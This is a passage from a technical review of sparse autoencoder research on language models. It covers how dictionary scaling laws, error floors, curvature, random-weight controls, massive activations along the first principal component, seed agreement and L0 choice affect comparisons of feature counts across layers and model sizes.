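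Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Zaher and colleagues, studied SAE error in the middle layers of Gemma 2. The part of the error that a linear function of the activation can't predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries became ten times wider. It could come from noise, from features that don't correspond to single directions, or from the SAE's own mistakes. The number of latents needed to reach a target error therefore depends partly on error that may be unrelated to undiscovered features.

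### Larger language models

The OpenAI researchers also trained dictionaries on smaller models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

If a larger model has a worse scaling exponent, the gap between the number of latents it needs and the number a small model needs widens as the target error falls. Suppose the exponent is 0.20 for a small model and 0.15 for a large one, and neither has an error floor. Halving the error takes 32 times as many latents for the small model and about 100 times as many for the large one. Quartering it takes about 1,000 and 10,000 times as many. No single ratio of latents to model size would then keep the two models' errors equal across targets.

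Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) offer a way to interpret the exponent in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In their simplest case, each feature is either on or off and one latent can reconstruct it perfectly. The best dictionary with n latents then covers the n most common features, and its error comes from the features it leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is

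pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)),

the total frequency of the omitted features falls as n^(−α). A smaller exponent therefore means that frequencies fall off more slowly, so rare features account for more of the activity.

On this interpretation, larger models have a longer tail of rare features. That would matter for superposition because, according to the theory, a layer can hold disproportionately more features only if the additional ones are rarer.

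But the researchers held k constant, and a larger model may have more features active on each token. A dictionary limited to 32 active latents would then have to leave more of them out, or use latents that each stand for a combination. Under the GPT-4 formula, a dictionary with 32 active latents needs 39 times as many latents in total as one with 128 to reach the same error, even though the network and its features are the same. A modest rise in the number of active features could therefore look like a large rise in the total number of features.

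The Pythia dictionaries that Lawson and colleagues trained don't separate feature count from density, because their widths grew with the models. Researchers would need to train dictionaries across a grid of widths and k values for each model size to see whether wider dictionaries or more active latents closed the gap.

### Scaling laws at every layer of Gemma 2

The GPT-4 law comes from a single layer. Zaher and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to the residual stream at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 dictionaries from Gemma Scope. They interpolated between dictionaries to compare layers at equal L0. They left the floor term out of the fit at most layers.

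At an L0 of 50, the exponent was high at the input, fell to a low in the middle layers, rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the model, and fell again in the final layers. The error rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle, dipped, and jumped at the end. The error's middle peak appeared at every level of L0, so it isn't caused by one choice of sparsity. It also resembles the middle peaks in active features in BERT and in the intrinsic dimension of larger models.

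The error profile across layers is less reliable than the exponents. Zaher and colleagues divided the error by the activation's squared length instead of its variance, which makes the error look smaller at layers with a large constant component, as with Llama Scope. The exponent is largely unaffected, because multiplying all the errors at one layer by a constant doesn't change the slope.

The exponents are also uncertain because most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, which differ by a factor of four in the 2B model and eight in the 9B model. Two widths can't distinguish a slow power law from a fast one that is approaching a floor. In the three layers of each model with more widths (up to seven), Zaher and colleagues also fitted the floor.

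| Three layers of Gemma 2 2B (5, 12 and 19) | Least curved layer | Most curved layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent without a floor | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Reduction in error from four times as many latents | 27% | 15% |
| Exponent after subtracting the floor | 0.38–0.40 | 0.38–0.40 |

When the fit has no error floor, a wider dictionary seems to help almost twice as much at one layer as at another. When the fit includes a floor, the reducible error falls equally fast at all three layers, but the amount of error left over differs. A low exponent at these layers therefore mostly reflects error that extra latents didn't remove, so a low exponent in the middle layers may not mean that they have a longer tail of rare features.

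The floor also affects the comparison with GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues note that the exponent for Gemma 2 2B at five-sixths of its depth is within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181, but only the GPT-4 fit includes a floor. When both fits include one, Gemma's exponent is about twice GPT-4's. That agrees with OpenAI's finding that larger models have worse exponents, although the dictionaries also differ in design and training. Design alone can change an exponent, since TopK dictionaries, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, improve faster with width than ReLU dictionaries.

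Training length is another complication. In the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the wider dictionary had a higher error than the narrower one at an L0 of 50. A fully trained wider dictionary should do at least as well, because it could contain the same latents as the narrower one and leave the rest unused. The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries also had less training per latent than the smaller ones. The researchers therefore describe their results as a property of the released dictionaries, which may scale differently from fully trained ones.

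### Curvature as an explanation for the floor

Zaher and colleagues attribute the remaining error to curvature. An SAE adds a few straight directions, so near any activation it can cover only a flat region. If the activations lie on a curved surface, they bend away from that region, and a dictionary limited to k active latents can't follow the bend exactly.

They estimated curvature by fitting one flat surface to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then measuring how much more variation the second surface missed. This measure alone predicted 98% of the variation between layers in the exponent for Gemma 2 2B and 93% for 9B. Together with intrinsic dimension, it also predicted the exponent in held-out blocks of neighbouring layers, which smooth functions of depth failed to do. So it contains information about individual layers beyond their position.

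In real layers, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together. To separate their effects, the researchers created 150 artificial surfaces, varying dimension and curvature independently, and trained dictionaries with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as dictionary width increased, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width, and dimension explained 23%. The dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

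If real layers behave this way, one layer can need a much wider dictionary than another without having more features. But the curvature measure may also give a high score to a layer with many sparse features, even if every feature has a straight direction. The activations in such a layer could form flat pieces that meet at angles, with one piece for each combination of active features. A larger neighbourhood would include more of these pieces, so a single flat surface would fit it worse.

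### How latents come to outnumber features

Feature splitting occurs when several latents in a wide dictionary replace one latent in a narrower dictionary. One latent for commas might become separate latents for commas in French, in computer code and in lists of names. The network may represent these as separate features, or it may represent only the broad feature, which the SAE has split. Reconstruction error can be low in either case. Shi and colleagues also note that an SAE can score well on common evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

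Limiting the number of active latents also favors dictionaries that combine features. Suppose a layer has features for 30 languages and 50 topics, and a typical token activates one of each. A dictionary with 80 latents needs two active latents for such a token. A dictionary with 1,500 latents can have one for each pair, such as "French and law", so it needs only one and can use the other to reduce the remaining error. The layer still has 80 features, but the larger dictionary has nearly 19 times as many latents.

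A wider dictionary has more ways to describe each activation, so error would fall to some extent with width whatever the layer contained. With 32 active latents, the choice of which ones are active can carry about 430 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. For this reason, the OpenAI researchers warn that comparing errors across widths isn't fair.

### Curved families of features

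Some features may form a continuous family that no single direction can represent. Days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents. Four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct any point exactly, but latents that fire on narrower arcs reduce the sparsity penalty. With 24 latents, each fired on only a small arc.

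Such a family, or feature manifold, can take latents away from rarer features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on one family falls as nᵢ^(−β) when the dictionary gives it nᵢ latents, and that feature frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)). The best allocation depends on which exponent is larger:

- If α < β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width N.
- If β < α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that find new features falls towards zero.

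In a simulation with α = 0.5, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because most of the latents went to one common family with a much smaller β.

Whether this happens in language models depends on α and β, which nobody knows. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing frequency and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their own formula is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the theory doesn't cover. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) reports steeper slopes of −1.00 to −1.20 in three dictionaries for the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, with a sharper fall among the rarest latents. Slopes of −1.00 to −1.20 would put α between 0 and 0.2.

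Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds about 7.5 times as many features, a much milder problem than in the simulation. But these estimates of α are partly circular, because splitting and feature families also change how often latents fire.

Real features vary in strength as well as in kind, and this may prevent the problem. When Michaud and colleagues let the points lie at different distances from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. At that rate, an eight-dimensional family would use about 16 latents. The dictionary would still overcount the family, but the overcount would not keep growing with width.

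Michaud and colleagues also checked dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If many latents covered one low-dimensional family, they should have neighbours with almost the same direction, but few latents did. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one dictionary the researchers examined closely, those neighbours never fired. This is evidence against heavy crowding on circles and similar shapes. It is weaker evidence about families with more dimensions, because a thousand latents scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions would typically have a nearest neighbour at a similarity of only about 0.9. The researchers do not settle the question.

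### Rare features that wide dictionaries miss

A dictionary can have too many latents for some features and none for others. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had 1, 4 and 34 million latents. According to Michaud and colleagues, these dictionaries learned latents for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occurred in the data. Even the largest would therefore lack latents for concepts below some frequency. It also had unused capacity, since most of its latents never fired.

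Unused latents don't show that a dictionary has found everything, because rare features are hard to learn. Suppose a concept occurs once per 100 million tokens. Training on 40 billion tokens, as for OpenAI's largest dictionary, would provide only 400 examples. Researchers often count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, so even a perfect latent for this concept would usually count as dead. Better training can reduce the number of dead latents, as OpenAI's methods left only 7% dead in its 16-million-latent dictionary, compared with up to 90% in tests without them.

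The training text needed for convergence also grows more slowly than the dictionary, roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4. A dictionary 128 times as wide would need about 23 times as many tokens, so each latent would get less than a fifth as much text on average. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that this trend must eventually break down, because latents would otherwise receive almost no training signal.

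### A feature count from neuron signs

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) counted concepts without training a dictionary. They ran a model on each token in its vocabulary separately and recorded only the sign of each dimension of the resulting vector. For each token, they found others with similar signs and divided them into groups. For "France", one group was for its capital and another was for nearby countries. They kept a group if its members agreed on more signs than expected by chance.

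| Model | Concepts in the token embeddings | Concepts in one residual-stream layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 480,798 | 422,645 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 400,164 | 682,323 |
| Mistral 7B | 37,327 | 81,006 |
| Qwen3-32B | 140,500 | 286,123 |

The method finds fewer concepts in the largest model than in either 4-billion-parameter model. This doesn't show that larger models have fewer features, because the method starts from each token in the vocabulary, and a model with more tokens has more starting points. Mistral 7B has only about 32,000 tokens and by far the fewest concepts. The method also misses any feature that depends on context, such as the topic of a passage, because it runs the model on one token at a time.

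The rule for merging groups affects the total too. Nalagatla and colleagues merged two groups if the tokens they shared made up at least 90% of the tokens found in either. A typical group has about 18 tokens. Two groups of 18 that share 17 tokens have 19 different tokens between them, an overlap of 89%, so they count as two concepts. The researchers report an average overlap of 0.000 between concepts, but this average could be near zero even with many near-duplicates, since most pairs of concepts would have no tokens in common.

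These counts therefore depend on the method at least as much as dictionary width does. They also cover only one layer per model besides the embeddings, so they don't show how the number of concepts changes with depth. In a separate test, the researchers could detect 98–100% of 175 preselected concepts at every layer of all four models.

### Why loss falls as models get wider

Larger models predict text better, and superposition may help explain by how much. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks much like those of Elhage and colleagues, but gave the features unequal frequencies. They controlled how much superposition the networks learned by adjusting a training term that shrinks or grows the weights.

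With weak superposition, a network represented only the most common features, and its loss came from the features it left out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature fell as i^(−α) with α above 1, the loss fell roughly as w^(−(α−1)), where w is the number of dimensions. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and its loss came from interference between them. That loss fell as 1/w for a wide range of frequency distributions.

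The geometry of overlapping directions explains the 1/w. If F directions of equal length share a space of w dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least

(F − w) / (w(F − 1)),

which is close to 1/w when F is much larger than w. Squared error depends on squared overlaps, so doubling w halves it.

Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted each model's loss as

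loss = C / w^a + constant,

where the constant depends on the model family and the test text. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on size. From published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to 1, though a little below it.

The comparison treats each token in the vocabulary as one feature and takes the feature directions from the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores. Squared overlaps between these directions did fall roughly as 1/w. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, and at that value weak superposition would predict almost no improvement with width. The evidence for strong superposition therefore concerns the model's output, and we can infer little from it about abstract features in the middle layers.

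Other mechanisms could also produce a loss of 1/w. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parameters do the same task with independent noise, so a larger model averages more of the noise away, but they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than necessary. Larger models also tend to be deeper, so the fitted effect of width includes the effect of depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss from limited depth shrinks at a similar rate, but they didn't measure it separately.

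Even if their explanation is right, we can infer almost nothing about how many features a model has from the 1/w law. In a space of 768 dimensions, the minimum squared overlap is only 1.5% higher for 5 million directions than for 50,000. A larger model could also improve without gaining any features, because under strong superposition the smaller model already represents them all and the extra width only reduces interference.

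The law is more sensitive to density. In the toy networks, loss was roughly proportional to the average number of active features. If that number grew in proportion to width, it would cancel the benefit of the extra width, and loss would stop falling. The fit to open models can't be used to test whether the number of active features inside the network grows this way, because each prediction has only one correct next token, whatever the model's size.

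## Control experiments on the layer and scale comparisons

Some differences between layers or model sizes can appear even if the features don't differ. Interpretability scores rise with model size even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A few very large activations can make middle layers look far easier to reconstruct than they are. Latents also respond to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, but that trend seems to require training.

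### SAEs on networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension and an L0 of 32. The researchers compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Difference from the trained model |
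|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | The same, but the token embeddings and output matrix stay as trained |
| Step 0 | The model before any training |
| Control | Trained weights, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

To score interpretability, a language model described each of 100 latents per SAE from examples of text that activated it. The model then used each description to judge which tokens in other examples would activate the latent.

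In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest they rose because the SAEs for larger models had more latents, so each latent could be more specific. If so, higher scores in larger models may reflect the SAE's width instead of the model's features.

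Reconstruction error didn't clearly distinguish trained from random networks either. It tended to fall with depth in both, so a fall in error alone doesn't show that later layers have learned sparser features. The usual loss-recovered score can't be used here, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

The entropy of a latent's activation over different tokens did separate trained networks from random ones. This entropy is zero for a latent that responds only to "the", and higher for one that responds to many different words. It rose with depth in trained networks but not in random ones, where it was usually lower. This supports the earlier finding that latents for single words are most concentrated near the input. But high entropy doesn't prove that a latent is abstract, because the control had high entropy at every layer.

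These experiments can't show whether the rise and fall in active features in BERT would also appear in a random network, because L0 was fixed at 32. Testing that would require training SAEs on a random network with the same penalty at every layer and letting L0 vary.

### Why random networks have interpretable latents

A random layer can preserve the sparsity of its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where D contains the feature directions and z the feature values, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

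Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the same features are active. A random network's activations can therefore reflect the density of features in the text even if the network has learned no features.

Random networks may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. With artificial data, the outputs were almost as sparse for Gaussian noise as for sums of sparse features. An MLP's output could therefore look sparser than its input even if the MLP had learned nothing.

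Heap and colleagues conclude only that average scores can't confirm that SAEs have found learned features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to find them. They also mention an earlier chess study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because its rare elements, such as uncommon words, already correspond to meanings.

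As another control, Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE latents in Pythia-70M with random directions and with directions from standard statistical methods. The SAE's advantage in interpretability shrank with depth. By layer 4, its latents scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. SAEs may work less well in late layers, but late latents may also be harder to describe from the input because their main role is to affect the output. A decline in interpretability scores therefore doesn't show that late layers have fewer features.

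### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and limited what the SAE could learn. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another let them change but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A third fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained the thresholds and decoder.

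The results below are for Gemma 2 2B. The first row uses JumpReLU SAEs and the others use BatchTopK.

| Test | Fully trained | Decoder near its start | Fixed decoder | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, L0 = 160 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability, L0 = 160 | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one latent, L0 = 225 | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

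The limit of 0.8 leaves substantial room for learning, since up to 36% of a direction's squared length can be new. If 73,728 directions start at random in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. Moving that direction as far as the limit allows could raise the similarity to about 0.67. The second column therefore doesn't describe an untrained dictionary.

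The fixed decoder is a stricter test. It leaves 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the fully trained SAE, so learned directions matter for reconstruction. But they made no difference to how well a single latent could detect a concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that when a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A wider dictionary has more latents that could match by chance, so when dictionaries grow with the model, the extra matches could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

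Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluations, not SAEs in general. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. The experiments covered only layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, which are too few layers to show whether the advantage of learned directions changes with depth.

### How a few activations dominate squared error

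FVU can be misleading when some activations are much larger than the rest. Suppose 990 tokens have activations at a distance of 1 from the mean, and ten have activations at a distance of 30. Those ten account for 9,000 of the total squared distance of 9,990. An SAE that reconstructs those ten perfectly and misses 20% of the variance on all the others has an FVU of only 2%.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this problem in ten language models. Massive activations are extreme values in a few dimensions, usually on a few tokens. Early MLPs produce them, and they make attention heads attend to those tokens. As a result, most of the variance can lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). If PC1 has a share w₁ of the variance, then

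FVU = w₁ × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU outside PC1.

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

PC1's share of the variance changes greatly with depth. The last column below is a separate calculation for an SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and misses exactly 15% of the remaining variance at every layer.

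| Site in Pythia-160M | PC1's share of variance | Reported FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 5% | 0.142 |
| Layer 1 | 21% | 0.118 |
| Layer 4 | 93% | 0.010 |
| Layer 8 | 87% | 0.019 |
| Layer 10 | 45% | 0.082 |
| Layer 11 | 64% | 0.054 |

Reported FVU varies 14-fold, even though the SAE reconstructs everything outside PC1 equally well. In untrained versions of the model, PC1 never accounted for more than about 5% of the variance. Trained and untrained networks could therefore have similar total errors but different errors outside PC1.

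Massive activations may also have lowered the effective feature count that Bereska and colleagues found in the middle of Pythia-70M's residual stream, since the first principal component accounts for 82% of the variance at layer 3.

### Layer rankings outside the dominant direction

Excluding PC1 changes how layers rank in published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan tested the Gemma Scope collections on the same text, leaving out the special start tokens. Within each model, the rows below compare dictionaries with the same width and similar L0.

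| Model and dictionary width | Layer | L0 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 6 | 76 | 0.186 | 0.197 |
| | 12 | 82 | 0.206 | 0.257 |
| | 22 | 72 | 0.248 | 0.259 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 | 9 | 49 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| | 21 | 58 | 0.175 | 0.272 |
| | 35 | 51 | 0.221 | 0.232 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 16,384 | 7 | 58 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| | 13 | 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| | 22 | 62 | 0.200 | 0.273 |

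By total FVU, the late layer is the hardest to reconstruct in all three models. Outside PC1, the middle layer is clearly the hardest in Gemma 2 9B, even though its dictionary has the highest L0 of the three. In the other two models, the middle and late layers are about equal. This fits the idea that middle layers have more active features, but other differences, such as curved families of features, could also raise the error.

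In Qwen 2.5 7B, prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 when Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average. In GPT-2, the same change raised loss from 3.93 to 4.73, but using the average for each token position almost eliminated the increase. FVU outside PC1 therefore leaves out a quantity that the models need for prediction, although a single number per token can represent it.

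Comparisons between model families also depend on which tokens researchers include. Leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but the share stayed above 99% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Rescaling activations before training can also reduce the problem. In Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside PC1 was typically a few percent above the total.

### Model sizes with and without PC1

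Delisle and Tan trained their own TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each model, with an L0 of 64 and four latents per dimension. They also trained "bypass" SAEs, which receive the activation with PC1 removed, and added PC1 back to the reconstruction before the language model used it.

The dictionaries compared here started training from different random seeds. A latent counts as shared if the other dictionary contains a latent whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. The last two columns cover the 50 most important latents, meaning those whose removal most increased prediction loss.

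| Model | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.020 | 0.113 | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.010 | 0.149 | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.009 | 0.227 | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.013 | 0.284 | 4.0% | 95.5% |

As models grow from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, total FVU falls by more than half, but FVU outside PC1 doubles. Lawson and colleagues found a steady FVU of about 0.1 across Pythia models, but FVU outside PC1 could have risen similarly there, depending on how they scaled the activations.

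The rise outside PC1 doesn't prove that larger models have more active features. An L0 of 64 is 12.5% of the number of dimensions in Pythia-70M but only 1.6% in Pythia-6.9B. Principal component analysis, which learns no sparse features, showed the same trend. The 64 components after PC1 left 34% of the remaining variance unexplained in the smallest model and 74% in the largest.

As model size increases, the most important latents agree less between seeds in standard SAEs but more in bypass SAEs. The standard SAE result alone could suggest that larger models have less well-defined features.

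### Why seeds disagree about important latents

A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 with one latent that points along it, or with two latents that point to either side of it and whose perpendicular components cancel. Many angles and perpendicular directions work equally well for the pair, so different seeds lead to different latents. Removing one of the two leaves the other's perpendicular component uncancelled, which damages predictions and makes the removed latent look important.

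These latents made up only about 1% of the active dictionary, but they were nearly all of the latents active on tokens with massive activations. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents on such tokens were at least partly aligned with PC1. An L0 of 64 on one of these tokens therefore doesn't mean that it has 64 separate features.

The training objective largely explains the disagreement. A penalty on total activation favours a single aligned latent, because latents at an angle need larger activations to produce the same result. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, agreement on the top 50 latents rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

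### Agreement between seeds by layer

In a separate experiment with two seeds, Delisle and Tan compared an early, a middle and the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. Each dictionary had 8,192 latents.

| Layer | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, bypass | All latents shared, standard | All latents shared, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 68% | 30% | 23% |
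| 12 | 93% | 8% | 92% | 63% | 62% |
| 23 | 11% | 96% | 92% | 65% | 64% |

For the most important latents, the large gap between the middle and last layers disappears with the bypass. The gap therefore comes from PC1 rather than from better-defined features in the last layer.

Agreement across the whole dictionary at layer 3 remains low after removing PC1. One possible explanation is that early layers have many features for particular tokens and short phrases. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so two dictionaries with only 8,192 latents each could learn different selections of these features. Comparing seeds at several dictionary widths would test this.

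Agreement also varied widely in other models, with Delisle and Tan finding that between 6% and 71% of all latents were shared across seeds at two additional layers per model. A list of latents from one early-layer dictionary may therefore depend heavily on the seed. Reconstruction error is much more stable. In GPT-2, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2% of the average error outside PC1.

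### Setting L0 too low or too high

An L0 that suits one layer may be wrong for another. Setting it too low does more damage than setting it too high, since many latents stay intact when L0 is too high. In a test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso where the true L0 was 11, an SAE with L0 set to 5 had errors in every latent, and the latents for frequent features were the most damaged. When L0 is too low, each latent absorbs parts of features that often occur with its own, and negative parts of features that rarely do.

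Using the same L0 for every layer can create a false difference between layers. Suppose an early layer has 30 active features per token and a middle layer has 100, and researchers set L0 to 50 for both. The early layer's dictionary could have many correct latents, while every latent in the middle layer's dictionary mixes features. The middle layer's features would then seem less clear, even if the network represents them just as distinctly. The same problem can affect comparisons between model sizes at a fixed L0.

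Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed searching for the L0 where dictionary directions are least similar. This search could be repeated at each layer. None of the Gemma Scope or Llama Scope collections sets L0 this way.

An SAE with the correct L0 may still fail to recover the true features. Korznikov and colleagues created 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave four types of SAE the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. The latter three types still explained about 67% of the variance.

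When feature densities varied from about 0.0003% to 6%, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other methods recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Two layers could therefore produce similar dictionaries even if one had many more rare features.

This test is difficult because the sparse-optimisation expression k ln(m/k) gives about 102 for these settings, close to the 100 dimensions available. The earlier test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso was much easier because it had fewer features than dimensions. Features in the harder test were independent, and Korznikov and colleagues expect recovery to be even harder with the dependent features of real text.

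### The missing knee in the error curve

If every token had exactly 100 equally strong features, reconstruction error should fall steadily until L0 reached 100 and then level off, and that bend would identify the correct L0. In practice, choosing L0 looks more like a gradual trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries trained with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstructed activations less accurately. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, the error outside PC1 was 0.183 at an L0 of 32, 0.149 at 64 and 0.113 at 128. Each doubling of L0 reduced the error by about the same amount, so it showed no sign of levelling off.

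There may therefore be no single correct L0, but the lack of a knee doesn't prove this. Suppose a token has 100 active features with perpendicular directions, and the i-th strongest contributes to the squared length in proportion to 1/i. The first 32 account for 78% of the squared length and the first 64 for 91%, while the hundredth adds only 0.2%. The curve would have no visible knee at 100, the true number of active features. Variation in the number of active features between tokens would smooth the curve further.

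Comparing layers over a range of L0 values removes the need to decide which value is correct, but PC1 and dictionary width can still affect how the layers rank.

### Which comparisons each control affects

| Control | Comparisons it weakens | Comparisons it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Random network weights | Average interpretability or reconstruction error across layers and sizes | The rise with depth in the range of tokens a latent responds to; the peak in intrinsic dimension, which untrained language models lack |
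| Random dictionary directions | Interpretability and concept-detection scores, especially between dictionaries of different widths | Large differences in reconstruction, after accounting for PC1 |
| Removing PC1 | Total FVU across layers and sizes; rankings of the most important latents | Error outside PC1 at matched width and L0 |
| Different seeds | Lists of individual latents, especially in early layers | Average reconstruction error |
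| Different L0 settings | The meaning and firing frequency of latents at one fixed L0 | Layer rankings that hold across a wide range of L0 |
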